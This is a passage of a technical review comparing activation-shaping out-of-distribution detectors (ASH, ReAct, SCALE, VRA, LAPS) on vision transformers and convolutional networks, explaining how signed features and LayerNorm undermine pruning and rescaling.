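Tuning ASH within its usual range of settings helps little. Guglielmo and Masana's tuned ASH-S scores only about four points above Zhao and colleagues' untuned version, and part of that gap may come from the different test images. The search behind the tuned result of 22.32% must have covered only heavier pruning. ASH-P with no pruning is the energy score, which reached 72.35%, so a search that included very light pruning should have found a setting close to that figure. People normally use ASH with heavier pruning,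 so the result is still a fair test of the method as published.

DICE, which prunes weights instead of features, outperformed the energy score on ViT-B/16 by 3.2 points in one study and 3.7 in the other. But Zhao and colleagues found that DICE lowered the AUROC on Swin-B from 60.14% to 50.10%.

ReAct is the clear exception among the rules that change features. It beat the energy score on ViT-B/16 in all four studies, and in three of them its gain was larger than on ResNet-50. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, it added 6.8 points on the transformer and 3.1 on the ResNet. Its AUROC was still eight points lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, because the energy score is lower there to begin with. Part of ReAct's gain also makes up for that low baseline. In Kim and colleagues' tests on the same transformer, the maximum softmax probability, which needs no shaping, reached 80.62%, about two points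 more than ReAct.

### Whether shaping methods collapse on transformers

In Yang and colleagues' results, ASH is the only activation-shaping method that collapses on ViT and Swin, although they write that such methods collapse on both. Their statement accompanies a chart of the best and worst method in each category, and it describes the worst one. On ViT-B/16, ReAct had the third-highest AUROC of the 17 detectors they compared and the lowest FPR95, at 57.7%, compared with 61.8% for their own method, CORE. On Swin-B, the energy score reached an AUROC of 84.0%, SCALE 85.0% and ReAct 86.7%, while ASH fell to 53.4%.

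SCALE falls between the two extremes. Its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is 71.0%, which is still far above chance but 8.3 points below the energy score in the same study. The gap was 3.7 points in the other two studies. SCALE showed no loss on Swin-B.

Zöngür and colleagues describe the weakness of shaping methods on vision transformers as known, citing the papers that introduced ReAct, ASH and SCALE. Those papers mainly tested convolutional networks, so they are not the best evidence for the claim. Zhao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison and remark that earlier studies had largely overlooked transformers. For ReAct, the claim holds only in the sense that its AUROC is lower on vision transformers than on ResNet-50. The claim would mislead a user who already has a ViT and wants to know whether to add ReAct to the energy score.

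Results on other transformers mostly follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also tested the larger ViT-L/16 and two sizes of Swin. ASH-P and ASH-S scored between 18% and 23% on all three, and ReAct beat the energy score by 9 to 20 points. The largest gain was on Swin-B, where ReAct raised the AUROC from 60.14% to 80.10%. Zhao and colleagues ran VRA with its original settings and got 17.64% on Swin-B. Kim and colleagues searched for suitable settings and got 71.80% on the same network, above the 64.20% they got with the energy score. The two studies used different test images, but the 54-point gap suggests that VRA depends far more on its settings than ASH does.

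The studies' ASH results also differ most on Swin-B. Kim and colleagues measured 23.63% for ASH-S, a clear reversal, while Yang and colleagues reported 53.4%, which is close to chance. Their results for the energy score itself differ by 20 points, so the networks they tested, which share a design but probably not their weights, may behave quite differently.

The ranking of the methods also varies between transformers. Kim and colleagues tested five, and ASH-S did worse than the energy score on all of them. On DeiT3-B, a ViT with a different training recipe, SCALE raised the AUROC from 77.71% to 80.49% and ReAct lowered it to 74.73%, whereas on ViT-B/16 SCALE lowered it and ReAct raised it. ASH-S also did worse than the energy score on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with signed features, so this failure is not unique to transformers.

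Results on smaller datasets are the clearest sign that the ViT design alone does not cause the reversal. Zhao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using eight OOD datasets for each. The table gives the average AUROC in percent, next to their ImageNet result.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 67.65 | 97.22 | 88.82 |
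| ReAct | 76.86 | 97.29 | 88.84 |
| VRA | 35.66 | 96.86 | 88.49 |
| ASH-P | 21.17 | 95.31 | 87.66 |
| ASH-B | 46.68 | 69.54 | 56.39 |
| ASH-S | 18.52 | 91.06 | 84.25 |

On the CIFAR networks, ASH-P loses only one or two points and ASH-S about five. None of the rules improves on the energy score by more than a tenth of a point. ASH-B still does badly, which suggests that replacing the features with a constant is itself harmful. The network design is the same in all three columns, so something else must contribute to the reversal on ImageNet. The training, the number of classes and the test images all changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

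### Why the reported false positive rates differ

The studies that agree on AUROC disagree on FPR95. For SCALE on ViT-B/16, Guglielmo and Masana report 89.52%, and the weighted average from Zöngür and colleagues is 89.7%. Kim and colleagues report 72.90%. The disagreement is not specific to SCALE or to transformers, as the energy score shows:

| Energy score alone | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 |
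|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guglielmo and Masana | 84.03 | 50.46 | 72.35 | 88.48 |
| Kim and colleagues | 83.71 | 64.91 | 72.05 | 70.83 |

The AUROCs match to within half a point, so the underlying scores are probably almost the same. But the FPR95 figures differ by 14 to 18 points, in opposite directions on the two networks.

The most likely reason is that the studies treat different groups as positive. For Kim and colleagues it is the ID pictures. Guglielmo and Masana don't specify the group, but other numbers in their paper allow a check. On ResNet-50, their energy scores have a mean of 17.16 and a standard deviation of 4.38 for ImageNet, and a mean of 11.39 and a standard deviation of 1.77 for iNaturalist. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, the two conventions would give very different results:

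- A threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures lies at 17.16 − 1.645 × 4.38 = 9.96. About 79% of iNaturalist pictures score higher, so the detector would accept them.
- A threshold that flags 95% of iNaturalist pictures lies at 11.39 + 1.645 × 1.77 = 14.30. About 26% of ImageNet pictures score lower, so the detector would flag them by mistake.

The reported FPR95 for this pair is 31.30%, much closer to 26% than to 79%. The scores are not exactly normally distributed, but the gap between those two figures is too wide for that to matter much.

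Zöngür and colleagues define FPR95 as Kim and colleagues do, yet their OpenOOD figure for the energy score on iNaturalist is also exactly 31.30%. In another table, which follows the older ImageNet test, they give 55.72% for the same score, network type and OOD collection, although the AUROC is almost the same (89.95% against 90.63%). The two tables probably use different conventions.

If this explanation is right, the two figures for SCALE on ViT-B/16 are error rates at different thresholds, and both are high. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD pictures, the detector wrongly flags about 90% of ordinary ones. When it is set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the detector misses about 73% of OOD ones. The corresponding figures on ResNet-50 are 34% and 39%.

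The choice of convention also changes how useful ReAct looks. Guglielmo and Masana found that it cuts the FPR95 on ViT-B/16 from 88.48% to 66.15%. Two other papers set the threshold to accept 95% of ID pictures and found almost no change. The FPR95 went from 70.83% to 70.81% in Kim and colleagues' results, and from 73.96% to 73.82% in Zhao and colleagues' results. ReAct therefore seems to reduce false alarms when a system must catch nearly all OOD pictures, but it makes almost no difference on this network when the system must accept nearly all ID pictures, despite a gain of seven to nine points in AUROC.

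## Negative features and the scaling factor

SCALE raises the energy score's AUROC by about 6 points on ResNet-50 but lowers it by about 4 on ViT-B/16. The best-supported explanation is that when some of a network's features are negative, the scaling factor r no longer measures how evenly the network responds.

### How negative values cancel in r

SCALE's multiplier is exp(r), where r = Q / Q_p, the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest ones. With the non-negative features of a ResNet, r is at least 1, so exp(r) is at least 2.72. Guglielmo and Masana point out that this lower limit disappears without a ReLU. Negative features lower Q but not Q_p, which includes only the largest features, so r can be close to zero or negative.

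Two invented vectors show the effect. Both have 5 and 4 as their top two features, and Q_p covers those two.

| Features | Q | Q_p | r | exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −3) | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| (5, 4, −1, −1, −2, −3, −3, −2) | −3 | 9 | −0.33 | 0.72 |

Suppose the head has no biases and gives both inputs a largest logit of 10. SCALE changes these logits to 12.5 and 7.2. The inputs have identical top features, so this difference comes entirely from their other features. If a ReLU first set the negative values to zero, the two multipliers would be 3.04 and 2.72, which are much closer together.

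The multipliers are also in the wrong order. SCALE is supposed to give larger multipliers to inputs that spread their response over many features. Ignoring signs, the top two features hold 50% of the total (9/18) in the first vector and 43% (9/21) in the second, so the second is more evenly spread, but it gets the smaller multiplier.

Rewriting r in terms of averages shows what it measures instead:

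r = (mean of all features / mean of the top features) / (share of features in the top group).

The ratio of the two means is a fair measure of evenness if no feature is negative. But if the features are centred on zero, the overall mean is close to zero however even they are, so r mainly reflects small shifts in that mean. Dividing by the share magnifies these shifts. For example, if the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the top group is the largest 15%, exp(r) is about 1.50 when the mean is 0.1 and about 0.63 when it is −0.1. Raising the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation therefore more than doubles the multiplier.

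Negative features also change how r depends on p, the percentile that defines the top group. With non-negative features, raising p never lowers r, because it can only shrink Q_p. With signed features, r falls at first, because leaving out the negative features makes Q_p larger. In the first vector of the table, r is 1 when the top group includes every feature, 0.20 when it includes the top four, and 0.40 when it includes only the top one. The theory of Xu and colleagues does not cover this case, because it models the features as a rectified Gaussian.

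exp(r) is positive even when r is negative, so the classifier still predicts the same classes, and checking its accuracy won't reveal any of this.

### What LayerNorm does to the sum

In ViT and Swin, the features come from a LayerNorm. Kim and colleagues note that LayerNorm centres the features on zero, but they do not work out how this affects r. The following derivation comes from neither of the two 2026 studies and uses only the definitions of LayerNorm and r.

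Call the normalised values, before the learned scale and shift, n_1, …, n_d. They add up to zero for every picture. The features are z_i = γ_i n_i + β_i, and their sum is

Q = Σ γ_i n_i + Σ β_i.

If every feature has the same scale γ, the first term is γ times zero, so Q equals B, the sum of the learned shifts. B is a constant of the network, so Q is the same for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. If the shifts are also all zero, Q and r are zero and exp(r) is 1. SCALE then leaves the features unchanged, and its score equals the energy score.

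If B is not zero, r = B / Q_p depends on the picture only through the size of its top features. Pictures with larger top features get a smaller multiplier when B is positive, which is how SCALE is meant to work, but a larger one when B is negative. The direction therefore depends on the sign of B, a sum that the training objective was not designed to control.

Trained networks have unequal scales. Writing γ̄ for their average, the sum becomes

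Q = B + Σ (γ_i − γ̄) n_i.

Q can now vary between pictures, but only according to where their large values fall. It is high when those values fall on features with an above-average learned scale. For example, let the normalised values be (5, 4, 1, 0, −2, −2, −3, −3), up to a common factor, with no shifts and a scale of 1 everywhere except for 1.2 on the first feature. Then Q = 1, Q_p = 10 and exp(r) = 1.11. Swapping the first value with the last gives Q = −0.6, Q_p = 9 and exp(r) = 0.94. SCALE therefore gives the two pictures different scaling factors, even though they have the same eight normalised values and their responses are equally evenly spread before the learned scales apply.

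The argument also covers Swin, because averaging over positions keeps the zero sum.

On these networks, r is therefore no longer linked to evenness. Measurements are needed to determine how much r varies in practice, which depends on the learned scales and shifts, and whether it happens to be higher for familiar pictures.

### Measured values of r

Kim and colleagues plotted r for ImageNet test pictures and the five OpenOOD collections. r was clearly larger for ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B it did not separate the two groups and was sometimes larger for the OOD pictures. They found similar overlaps and reversals in four more networks with signed features.

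The detection results give a rough idea of how well r alone separates the groups, which the plots don't quantify. If r carried no information, SCALE's AUROC should be close to that of the energy score. This was roughly the case on Swin-B, where SCALE scored 63.58% and the energy score 64.20%. On SwinV2-B, a revised version of the same design, scaling lowered the AUROC from 72.82% to 51.24%. SCALE fell below 50% on SSB-hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O, although the energy score alone reached between 66% and 72% on each. An uninformative factor could weaken the ranking, but it would not be expected to push it below chance on three datasets, so r was probably higher for unfamiliar images on this network.

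Kim and colleagues also tested the suspected cause directly by computing r from absolute values. This raised SCALE's AUROC on six of seven networks with signed features and left it unchanged on the seventh.

### Convolutional networks with negative features

ResNets and vision transformers differ in much more than the sign of their features, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Convolutional networks with signed features help separate the effect of sign from the effects of the other differences. Both 2026 studies tested two such families: ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices from transformers, and EfficientNet, a family of compact networks with an older design.

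SCALE lowered AUROC on EfficientNet in both studies. Guglielmo and Masana found a drop from 76.76% to 59.05% on EfficientNet-B0, and Kim and colleagues found a drop from 66.60% to 50.79% on the slightly larger EfficientNet-B1. Both drops are several times as large as the one on ViT-B/16, even though EfficientNet lacks the self-attention that defines a transformer.

MobileNetV2 is a good comparison for EfficientNet, which uses much the same building blocks but replaces the ReLU-type activation with a smoother function that lets some negative values through. On MobileNetV2, SCALE raised the AUROC from 81.33% to 86.66%. The two networks differ in other ways, including their training, but they are far more alike than a ResNet and a ViT.

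A third set of results supports the same conclusion. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) tested SCALE on eight ImageNet networks with a partly different set of OOD datasets. The table gives the average far-OOD AUROC, in percent, for six of the networks.

| Network | Design | Features | Energy alone | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | convolutional | rectified | 87.86 | 93.54 |
| DenseNet-201 | convolutional | rectified | 87.15 | 92.70 |
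| RegNet-Y-16 | convolutional | rectified | 93.82 | 94.16 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | convolutional | signed | 81.13 | 62.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | signed | 76.34 | 72.32 |
| Swin-B | transformer | signed | 63.99 | 66.77 |

SCALE has its lowest result on the convolutional EfficientNetV2-L, below both transformers. The sign of the features predicts these results better than the type of network does, though not perfectly. SCALE helped a little on Swin-B. It lowered the near-OOD AUROC on RegNet-Y-16 from 84.76% to 82.90% and also hurt the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, although both networks have rectified features. Rectified features make r meaningful, but they don't ensure that r is higher for familiar pictures.

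The results for ConvNeXt are less consistent. On the small ConvNeXt-T, Guglielmo and Masana measured a drop from 69.36% with the energy score to 60.10% with SCALE. On the larger ConvNeXt-B, SCALE outperformed the energy score in both studies, with 65.22% against 59.36% in one and 64.32% against 57.63% in the other. DeiT3-B, the ViT with a different training recipe, also has signed features and improved with SCALE.

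These gains may have little to do with r, even though they look like counterexamples. After strong scaling, the energy score is close to exp(r) times the largest logit. The largest logit can also serve as a score without scaling, so comparing SCALE with it gives a rough idea of how much useful information r adds. The table compares the two using the results of Kim and colleagues, as average AUROC in percent over the five collections. The last column gives the percentile they selected for SCALE by tuning over a range of 65 to 95.

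| Network | Features | Energy alone | Largest logit alone | SCALE | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | rectified | 83.71 | 84.00 | 90.24 | 85 |
| ResNet-101 | rectified | 84.31 | 84.52 | 90.37 | 85 |
| MobileNetV2 | rectified | 81.33 | 81.61 | 86.66 | 85 |
| ConvNeXt-B | signed | 57.63 | 73.80 | 64.32 | 95 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | signed | 66.60 | 74.38 | 50.79 | 65 |
| ViT-B/16 | signed | 72.05 | 77.08 | 68.31 | 65 |
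| Swin-B | signed | 64.20 | 72.15 | 63.58 | 95 |
| SwinV2-B | signed | 72.82 | 78.12 | 51.24 | 65 |
| DeiT3-B | signed | 77.71 | 81.49 | 80.49 | 90 |
| BEiTv2-B | signed | 78.72 | 81.51 | 66.84 | 65 |

SCALE beats the largest logit by 5 to 6 points on all three rectified networks but does worse than it on all seven signed networks. On two of the signed networks, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B, SCALE improves on the energy score. These gains are weak evidence that r itself was informative, because multiplying every image's logits by the same constant above 1 would also move the energy score toward the largest logit. On ConvNeXt-B, most of the improvement came from Textures and OpenImage-O, where the energy score alone was close to chance.

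The tuned percentiles also fit this account. Tuning chose the 65th percentile, the lowest available, for exactly the four networks on which SCALE did worse than the energy score by more than a point. At that setting, r is closest to zero and SCALE changes the scores least, as long as the top 35% of the features are positive. For normally distributed features with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, exp(r) is about 1.28 at the 65th percentile and 2.52 at the 95th. Tuning therefore seems to have reduced the damage by choosing the weakest scaling available.

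These three studies show that SCALE can fail even on convolutional networks. Every transformer they include has signed features, so they do not test whether SCALE would work on a transformer with rectified features.

### Which operation makes the features negative

The two 2026 studies trace the negative features to different operations. Guglielmo and Masana list each network with its activation function, the non-linear step inside its layers: GELU for ConvNeXt and DeiT (a ViT trained with a more data-efficient recipe), and SiLU for EfficientNet. Kim and colleagues also name SiLU for EfficientNet, but they name LayerNorm for ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt. Yang and colleagues point to LayerNorm to explain ASH's poor results on transformers.

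GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU. They leave large positive inputs almost unchanged and turn large negative inputs into values close to zero, but moderately negative inputs give slightly negative outputs. The lowest output is about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. Either function could make features negative if only pooling came after it, so whether it does depends on the order of the network's last operations.

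| Network | Last operations before the head | Source of the negative features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU, then average pooling | none |
| EfficientNet | SiLU, then average pooling | SiLU |
| ConvNeXt | average pooling, then LayerNorm | LayerNorm |
| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm, then selection of the class token | LayerNorm |
| Swin | LayerNorm, then average pooling | LayerNorm |

In the last layer of a ViT, GELU sits between two linear steps. The second step combines GELU's outputs using weights of both signs, the network adds the result to the existing tokens, and LayerNorm then centres each token on zero. The features would therefore still take both positive and negative values if ReLU replaced GELU. Much the same holds for Swin and ConvNeXt. Kim and colleagues found long tails on both sides of zero in these networks, and the negative tail would be impossible if GELU's floor of −0.17 still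 applied.

For EfficientNet, SiLU is the right explanation. The network's features have no long negative tail, and Kim and colleagues describe those of EfficientNet-B1 as predominantly non-negative. Such small negative values do so much harm because r depends on sums, and EfficientNet-B1 has 1,280 features. If 600 of them averaged −0.1, they would cancel 60 units of positive response.

Cancellation in r applies to all four architectures, but the derivation from LayerNorm applies only to ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt, because EfficientNet has no LayerNorm. EfficientNet is therefore a cleaner convolutional control than ConvNeXt, which has a final LayerNorm, as the transformers do.

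The problem is also common outside vision transformers. Guglielmo and Masana examined ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers on a public leaderboard and found that only two, a RegNet and a ResNet, had rectified features. To judge whether r will be meaningful for a new network, it is more useful to know the operations just before the head than whether the network is convolutional or a transformer. Those operations don't show whether other shaping rules will work, since ASH-P reverses the ranking on ViT-B/16 without using r.

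## Pruning and clipping when features are dense and two-sided

Cancellation in the scaling factor explains why SCALE loses accuracy on ViT-B/16. Neither ASH-P nor ReAct uses that factor, but ASH-P scores only about 22% on the same model, far below SCALE, while ReAct beats the energy score. ASH-P sets the lowest feature values to zero, and ReAct lowers the highest. In a network with signed features, the lowest values can matter as much as the highest.

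### What pruning removes from a signed vector

ASH removes an image's lowest-valued features. Djurisic and colleagues tested it on networks with rectified features, where the lowest values are zero or close to it, and removing a feature of 0.02 barely changes any logit. But ASH ranks features by value rather than magnitude. When features can be negative, it removes the most negative ones, and a feature of −3 can affect a logit as much as a feature of +3.

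A negative feature raises a class's logit wherever that class's weight is also negative, because the product of the two is positive. Consider an invented class with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and no bias, and two pictures that the network assigns to it:

- ID picture: (5, 4, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −3)
- OOD picture: (6, 5, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1)

The table shows the logit of this class under each rule. ReAct and VRA cap features at 3, and VRA also sets negative features to zero. For the other rules, the "largest" features are the top two.

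| Rule | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| ReAct | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| ASH-P | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| ASH-S | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| SCALE | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| VRA | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Negative features contribute 4.0 of the ID picture's 8.5 points but only 1.0 of the OOD picture's 6.5. ASH-P removes these contributions, which puts the OOD picture ahead, 5.5 to 4.5. ASH-S widens that gap because the ID picture's negative features also shrink its scaling factor. SCALE also reverses the order in this example, through cancellation alone, but on the real ViT-B/16 cancellation lowers AUROC by only about four points. ReAct doesn't change the negative features, and it increases the ID picture's lead from 2 to 3.

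The example shows one way the reversal could happen, but its numbers were chosen to produce the effect, so real transformers may not behave this way. Still, there is some theoretical reason to expect negative features to matter. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) describes neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network fits its training data. In the limit, once the overall mean is subtracted, the average feature vector of each class points in the same direction as that class's weight vector. Each feature of a typical ID picture then has the same sign as its weight, so negative features also raise the class's score.

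In this ideal case, if the features are proportional to the weights and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, keeping the highest 35% of features preserves only 49% of the logit. If the features and weights had the same magnitudes but were all positive, it would preserve 83%. Yang and colleagues point out that real networks converge imperfectly to this limit, which leaves structure in the features that the weights do not share.

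The theory behind SCALE also predicts that pruning hurts, but its reasoning does not hold for signed features. Xu and colleagues treat a drop in the feature sum as a drop in the energy score. In the example, pruning raises the ID picture's sum from 2 to 9 but cuts its logit from 8.5 to 4.5.

### How closely existing measurements test this explanation

A direct test would measure how much the negative features of ViT-B/16 contribute to the largest logit, separately for ID and OOD images. A method from Zhao and colleagues could do this. They divided the range of feature values into 100 equal intervals. For each image, they multiplied every feature by its weight for the predicted class and added up the products within each interval. These 100 sums add up to the largest logit, apart from the bias and any values outside the range, so they measure how much each interval contributes to it.

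They then looked for the best multiplier for each interval, using ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data. With the overall size of the multipliers fixed, the best choice is proportional to the difference between the average ID and OOD contributions. For ResNet-50, the multipliers for low feature values were negative. Low values therefore add more, on average, to the largest logit for iNaturalist images than for ImageNet images, and removing them helps detection. This supports pruning on ResNet-50, where ASH-P improves on the energy score. The plotted result covers only ResNet-50, so it doesn't show what the lowest values do in a transformer.

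For networks with signed features, Kim and colleagues split the largest logit into the contributions that raise it and those that lower it, then computed the lowering contributions' share of the total magnitude. This share tended to be higher for OOD images on every network they plotted, including ViT-B/16. If the same is true among the negative features alone, pruning them removes mostly raising contributions from ID images and relatively more lowering contributions from OOD images, which would push the two groups' scores towards or past each other. But the measure combines positive and negative features, so it can't confirm that the pattern holds for the negative ones alone.

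DICE offers weaker evidence. It prunes the weights with the lowest average contribution to a logit, so it keeps a negative weight that usually multiplies a large negative feature. This fits its gain of about three points over the energy score on ViT-B/16. However, taking the sign of the contribution into account is not enough to make pruning safe, since Guglielmo and Masana found that DICE lowered the AUROC from 69.36% to 57.78% on ConvNeXt-T and from 76.76% to 43.32% on EfficientNet-B0.

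### Separating pruning from rescaling

If pruning worsens detection by removing large negative features, it should hurt most on networks that have them. Rescaling should follow a different pattern, because many small negative values are enough to distort the scaling factor. The table compares the two using results from Guglielmo and Masana, given as the change in AUROC relative to the energy score, in percentage points.

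| Network | Negative features | ASH-P | SCALE | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | +1.4 | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | small | −13.5 | −17.7 | +7.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | small and large | −37.7 | −9.3 | +8.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | small and large | −42.5 | +5.9 | +21.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | small and large | −50.0 | −3.7 | +6.8 |

Of the four signed networks, EfficientNet-B0 is the one that SCALE harms most and ASH-P harms least. On ConvNeXt-B, SCALE helps, while ASH-P lowers the AUROC to 16.89%. Pruning and rescaling therefore fail for at least partly different reasons. These results also fit the explanation that large negative features make pruning harmful, although four networks are a small sample and they differ in many other ways.

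Tuning could not make ASH-S keep the negative features. Kim and colleagues tested settings that remove between 65% and 95% of the features. If at least 35% of an image's features are positive, even removing 65% discards every negative one. They selected 65% by validation on six of their seven signed networks, including ViT-B/16, where the AUROC was still only 22.89%.

Pruning signed features is not always harmful, as ASH-P's small losses on the CIFAR versions of ViT-B/16 showed. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports an even clearer exception, in which ASH scored above 90% on each of the five OpenOOD collections with a ViT-B/16. The same method averaged 56.57% on a Swin v2 network. The ViT scored 90.60% on SSB-hard, compared with about 77% for SCALE on ResNet-50, so this ViT separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs unusually well.

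These exceptions limit the explanation. Removing the negative features removes some of the evidence that a picture is ID, but it reverses the ranking of ID and OOD pictures only if the remaining positive features favour OOD pictures. Whether they do depends on the trained network. The shape of its feature distribution is one clue.

### Evenly spread features or heavy tails

Yang and colleagues attribute ASH's failure to a lack of sparsity. They argue that ASH is designed for a few strong features among many near zero, but LayerNorm leaves a transformer's features uniformly distributed. Their plots show isolated spikes for OOD images on a convolutional network, while the features on ViT are symmetric, with no clear separation between ID and OOD.

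Kim and colleagues plotted the density of individual values for the same kind of features on a logarithmic scale. They found that the values from OOD pictures have heavier tails on both sides of zero than those from ID pictures, meaning that very large positive and very large negative values are both more common in OOD pictures.

The two descriptions are partly compatible. Extreme values are rare, so they are easy to miss in a plot with an ordinary scale, and averaging each feature over many images would hide them further. Yang and colleagues are right that these features are dense, meaning that few are exactly zero. But LayerNorm fixes only the mean and variance of the normalised values and doesn't make them uniform. A uniform distribution with mean zero and variance one has no values beyond ±1.73, so it can't have long tails.

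The detection results also favour heavy tails. If the features did not differ between the two groups, pruning would give an AUROC near 50% instead of reversing the ranking. With ASH-S on ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 9.75% on iNaturalist and 34.41% on SSB-hard, which most resembles the training classes. The reversal is much stronger on images that clearly differ from the training classes than on similar ones, as expected if the pruned features still carry information about familiarity but in the wrong direction.

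Guglielmo and Masana plotted the sorted features of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, which differ strongly between ID and OOD images at both ends of the ranking. They describe the shifts as going in opposite directions, which could mean that the top values rise and the bottom values fall. That would match heavier tails on both sides. They could also mean that the two networks shift in opposite ways, which would not match.

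Heavier tails alone probably can't produce the full reversal. LayerNorm gives every picture's normalised features the same variance, so a picture with a few extreme values must have smaller ones elsewhere. A normal distribution and a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, both with mean zero and variance one, show the consequence:

| Features kept | Average, normal | Average, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
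| top 10% | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| top 35% | 1.06 | 0.96 |

A picture with heavier-tailed features keeps the larger total under heavy pruning but the smaller total under mild pruning. Yet ASH-S reversed the ranking on ViT-B/16 even when it kept 35% of the features, so the class weights must matter too. One plausible reason is that with 1,000 classes available, the network will tend to assign an OOD picture with a few extreme features to a class that gives those features large positive weights.

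### Why ReAct still works, and what it misses

ReAct changes only the values above its ceiling. On ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues set the ceiling at the 90th percentile of the training features, so about 90% of the feature values for in-distribution images pass through unchanged. These include all the negative values, so ReAct keeps the support they add to the logit.

The ceiling also acts on large feature values, which OOD pictures have in excess. A ceiling at the 90th percentile of the normal distribution above (1.28) lowers the average feature by 0.047 for that distribution and by 0.058 for the Laplace distribution. ReAct therefore lowers the average more for the heavier-tailed picture, much as it does on ResNet-50, and this does not require the features to be non-negative.

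A ceiling alone is weak because it limits only the positive tail. Suppose a second OOD picture has the features (1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, −5, −6). Its logit for the class from the earlier example is 6.5, most of which comes from the two extreme negative values. A ceiling of 3 doesn't change this logit but lowers the ID picture's from 8.5 to 7.0, so the ID picture's lead shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5. Adding a floor of −3 would reduce the OOD logit to 4.0 and leave the ID logit at 7.0, for a lead of 3.0.

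LAPS, a method from 2024, uses training data to set a lower and an upper limit for each feature and moves any value outside them to the nearest limit. The table compares its average AUROC, in percent, with that of ReAct and VRA, using results from Kim and colleagues.

| Network | Features | ReAct | LAPS | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | rectified | 86.92 | 86.34 | 87.69 |
| MobileNetV2 | rectified | 83.36 | 86.40 | 84.01 |
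| EfficientNet-B1 | signed | 77.71 | 79.41 | 78.33 |
| ConvNeXt-B | signed | 80.10 | 84.76 | 69.10 |
| Swin-B | signed | 81.47 | 83.22 | 71.80 |
| SwinV2-B | signed | 84.87 | 85.13 | 77.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | signed | 78.71 | 80.25 | 41.40 |
| DeiT3-B | signed | 74.73 | 83.81 | 41.36 |
| BEiTv2-B | signed | 84.94 | 86.04 | 38.95 |

LAPS beats ReAct on all seven signed networks, by 0.3 to 9.1 points. The largest gain is on DeiT3-B, where ReAct does worse than the energy score. These results suggest that clipping the negative tail also helps. But they don't isolate the effect of the lower limit, because LAPS also sets separate limits for each feature, and it gains three points even on MobileNetV2, which has no negative features.

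### Why VRA fails when it cuts low values

VRA combines a ceiling that works on ViT-B/16 with a lower cut that removes the negative features. Kim and colleagues never placed that cut below the median of the training features. On ViT-B/16, the tuned cut was at the median, the mildest option, and the ceiling was at the 80th percentile. Since the features centre on zero, a cut at the median removes nearly all the negative values. VRA moves a feature of −3 to zero, whereas LAPS raises it only to its lower limit, which keeps much of the feature's support for the class.

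In the invented example, VRA gives both pictures a logit of 3.0. Its lower cut removes the ID picture's advantage in the negative features, and its ceiling removes the OOD picture's advantage in the positive ones. The ceiling probably also explains why VRA's average of 41.40% on ViT-B/16 is closer to chance than the 22.89% of ASH-S, which does not cap the largest values. VRA's results range from 17.86% on iNaturalist to 66.39% on Textures.

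EfficientNet-B1 has signed features but no long negative tail, so VRA's lower cut should remove little of value, and VRA does slightly better there than ReAct. On the other six signed networks, VRA does worse than ReAct, by 7 to 11 points on Swin-B, SwinV2-B and ConvNeXt-B and by 33 to 46 points on ViT-B/16, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B. The loss of negative feature values explains why VRA does worse on these six networks, but not why the gap is so much larger on the last three.

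## What the base score and the training recipe contribute

The shaping rules discussed so far all change the features and then compute the energy score from them. On ViT-B/16 the energy score is weak even without shaping, so part of the loss does not come from clipping, pruning or rescaling.

### Splitting SCALE's loss

About half of SCALE's drop in performance from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 comes from the energy score. The rest comes from shaping, which improves detection on ResNet-50 but worsens it on ViT-B/16.

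The table splits the drop the same way for all seven networks with signed features, using results from Kim and colleagues. The part due to shaping is SCALE's drop minus the energy score's drop. The last three columns are in percentage points relative to ResNet-50. ResNet-50's AUROC is 90.24% with SCALE, 83.71% with the energy score and 81.21% with the maximum softmax probability.

| Network | Maximum softmax, AUROC | Energy, AUROC | SCALE's total drop | Due to the energy score | Due to shaping |
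|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62 | 72.05 | 21.9 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Swin-B | 79.33 | 64.20 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 7.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.75 | 72.82 | 39.0 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01 | 77.71 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81 | 78.72 | 23.4 | 5.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33 | 57.63 | 25.9 | 26.1 | −0.2 |
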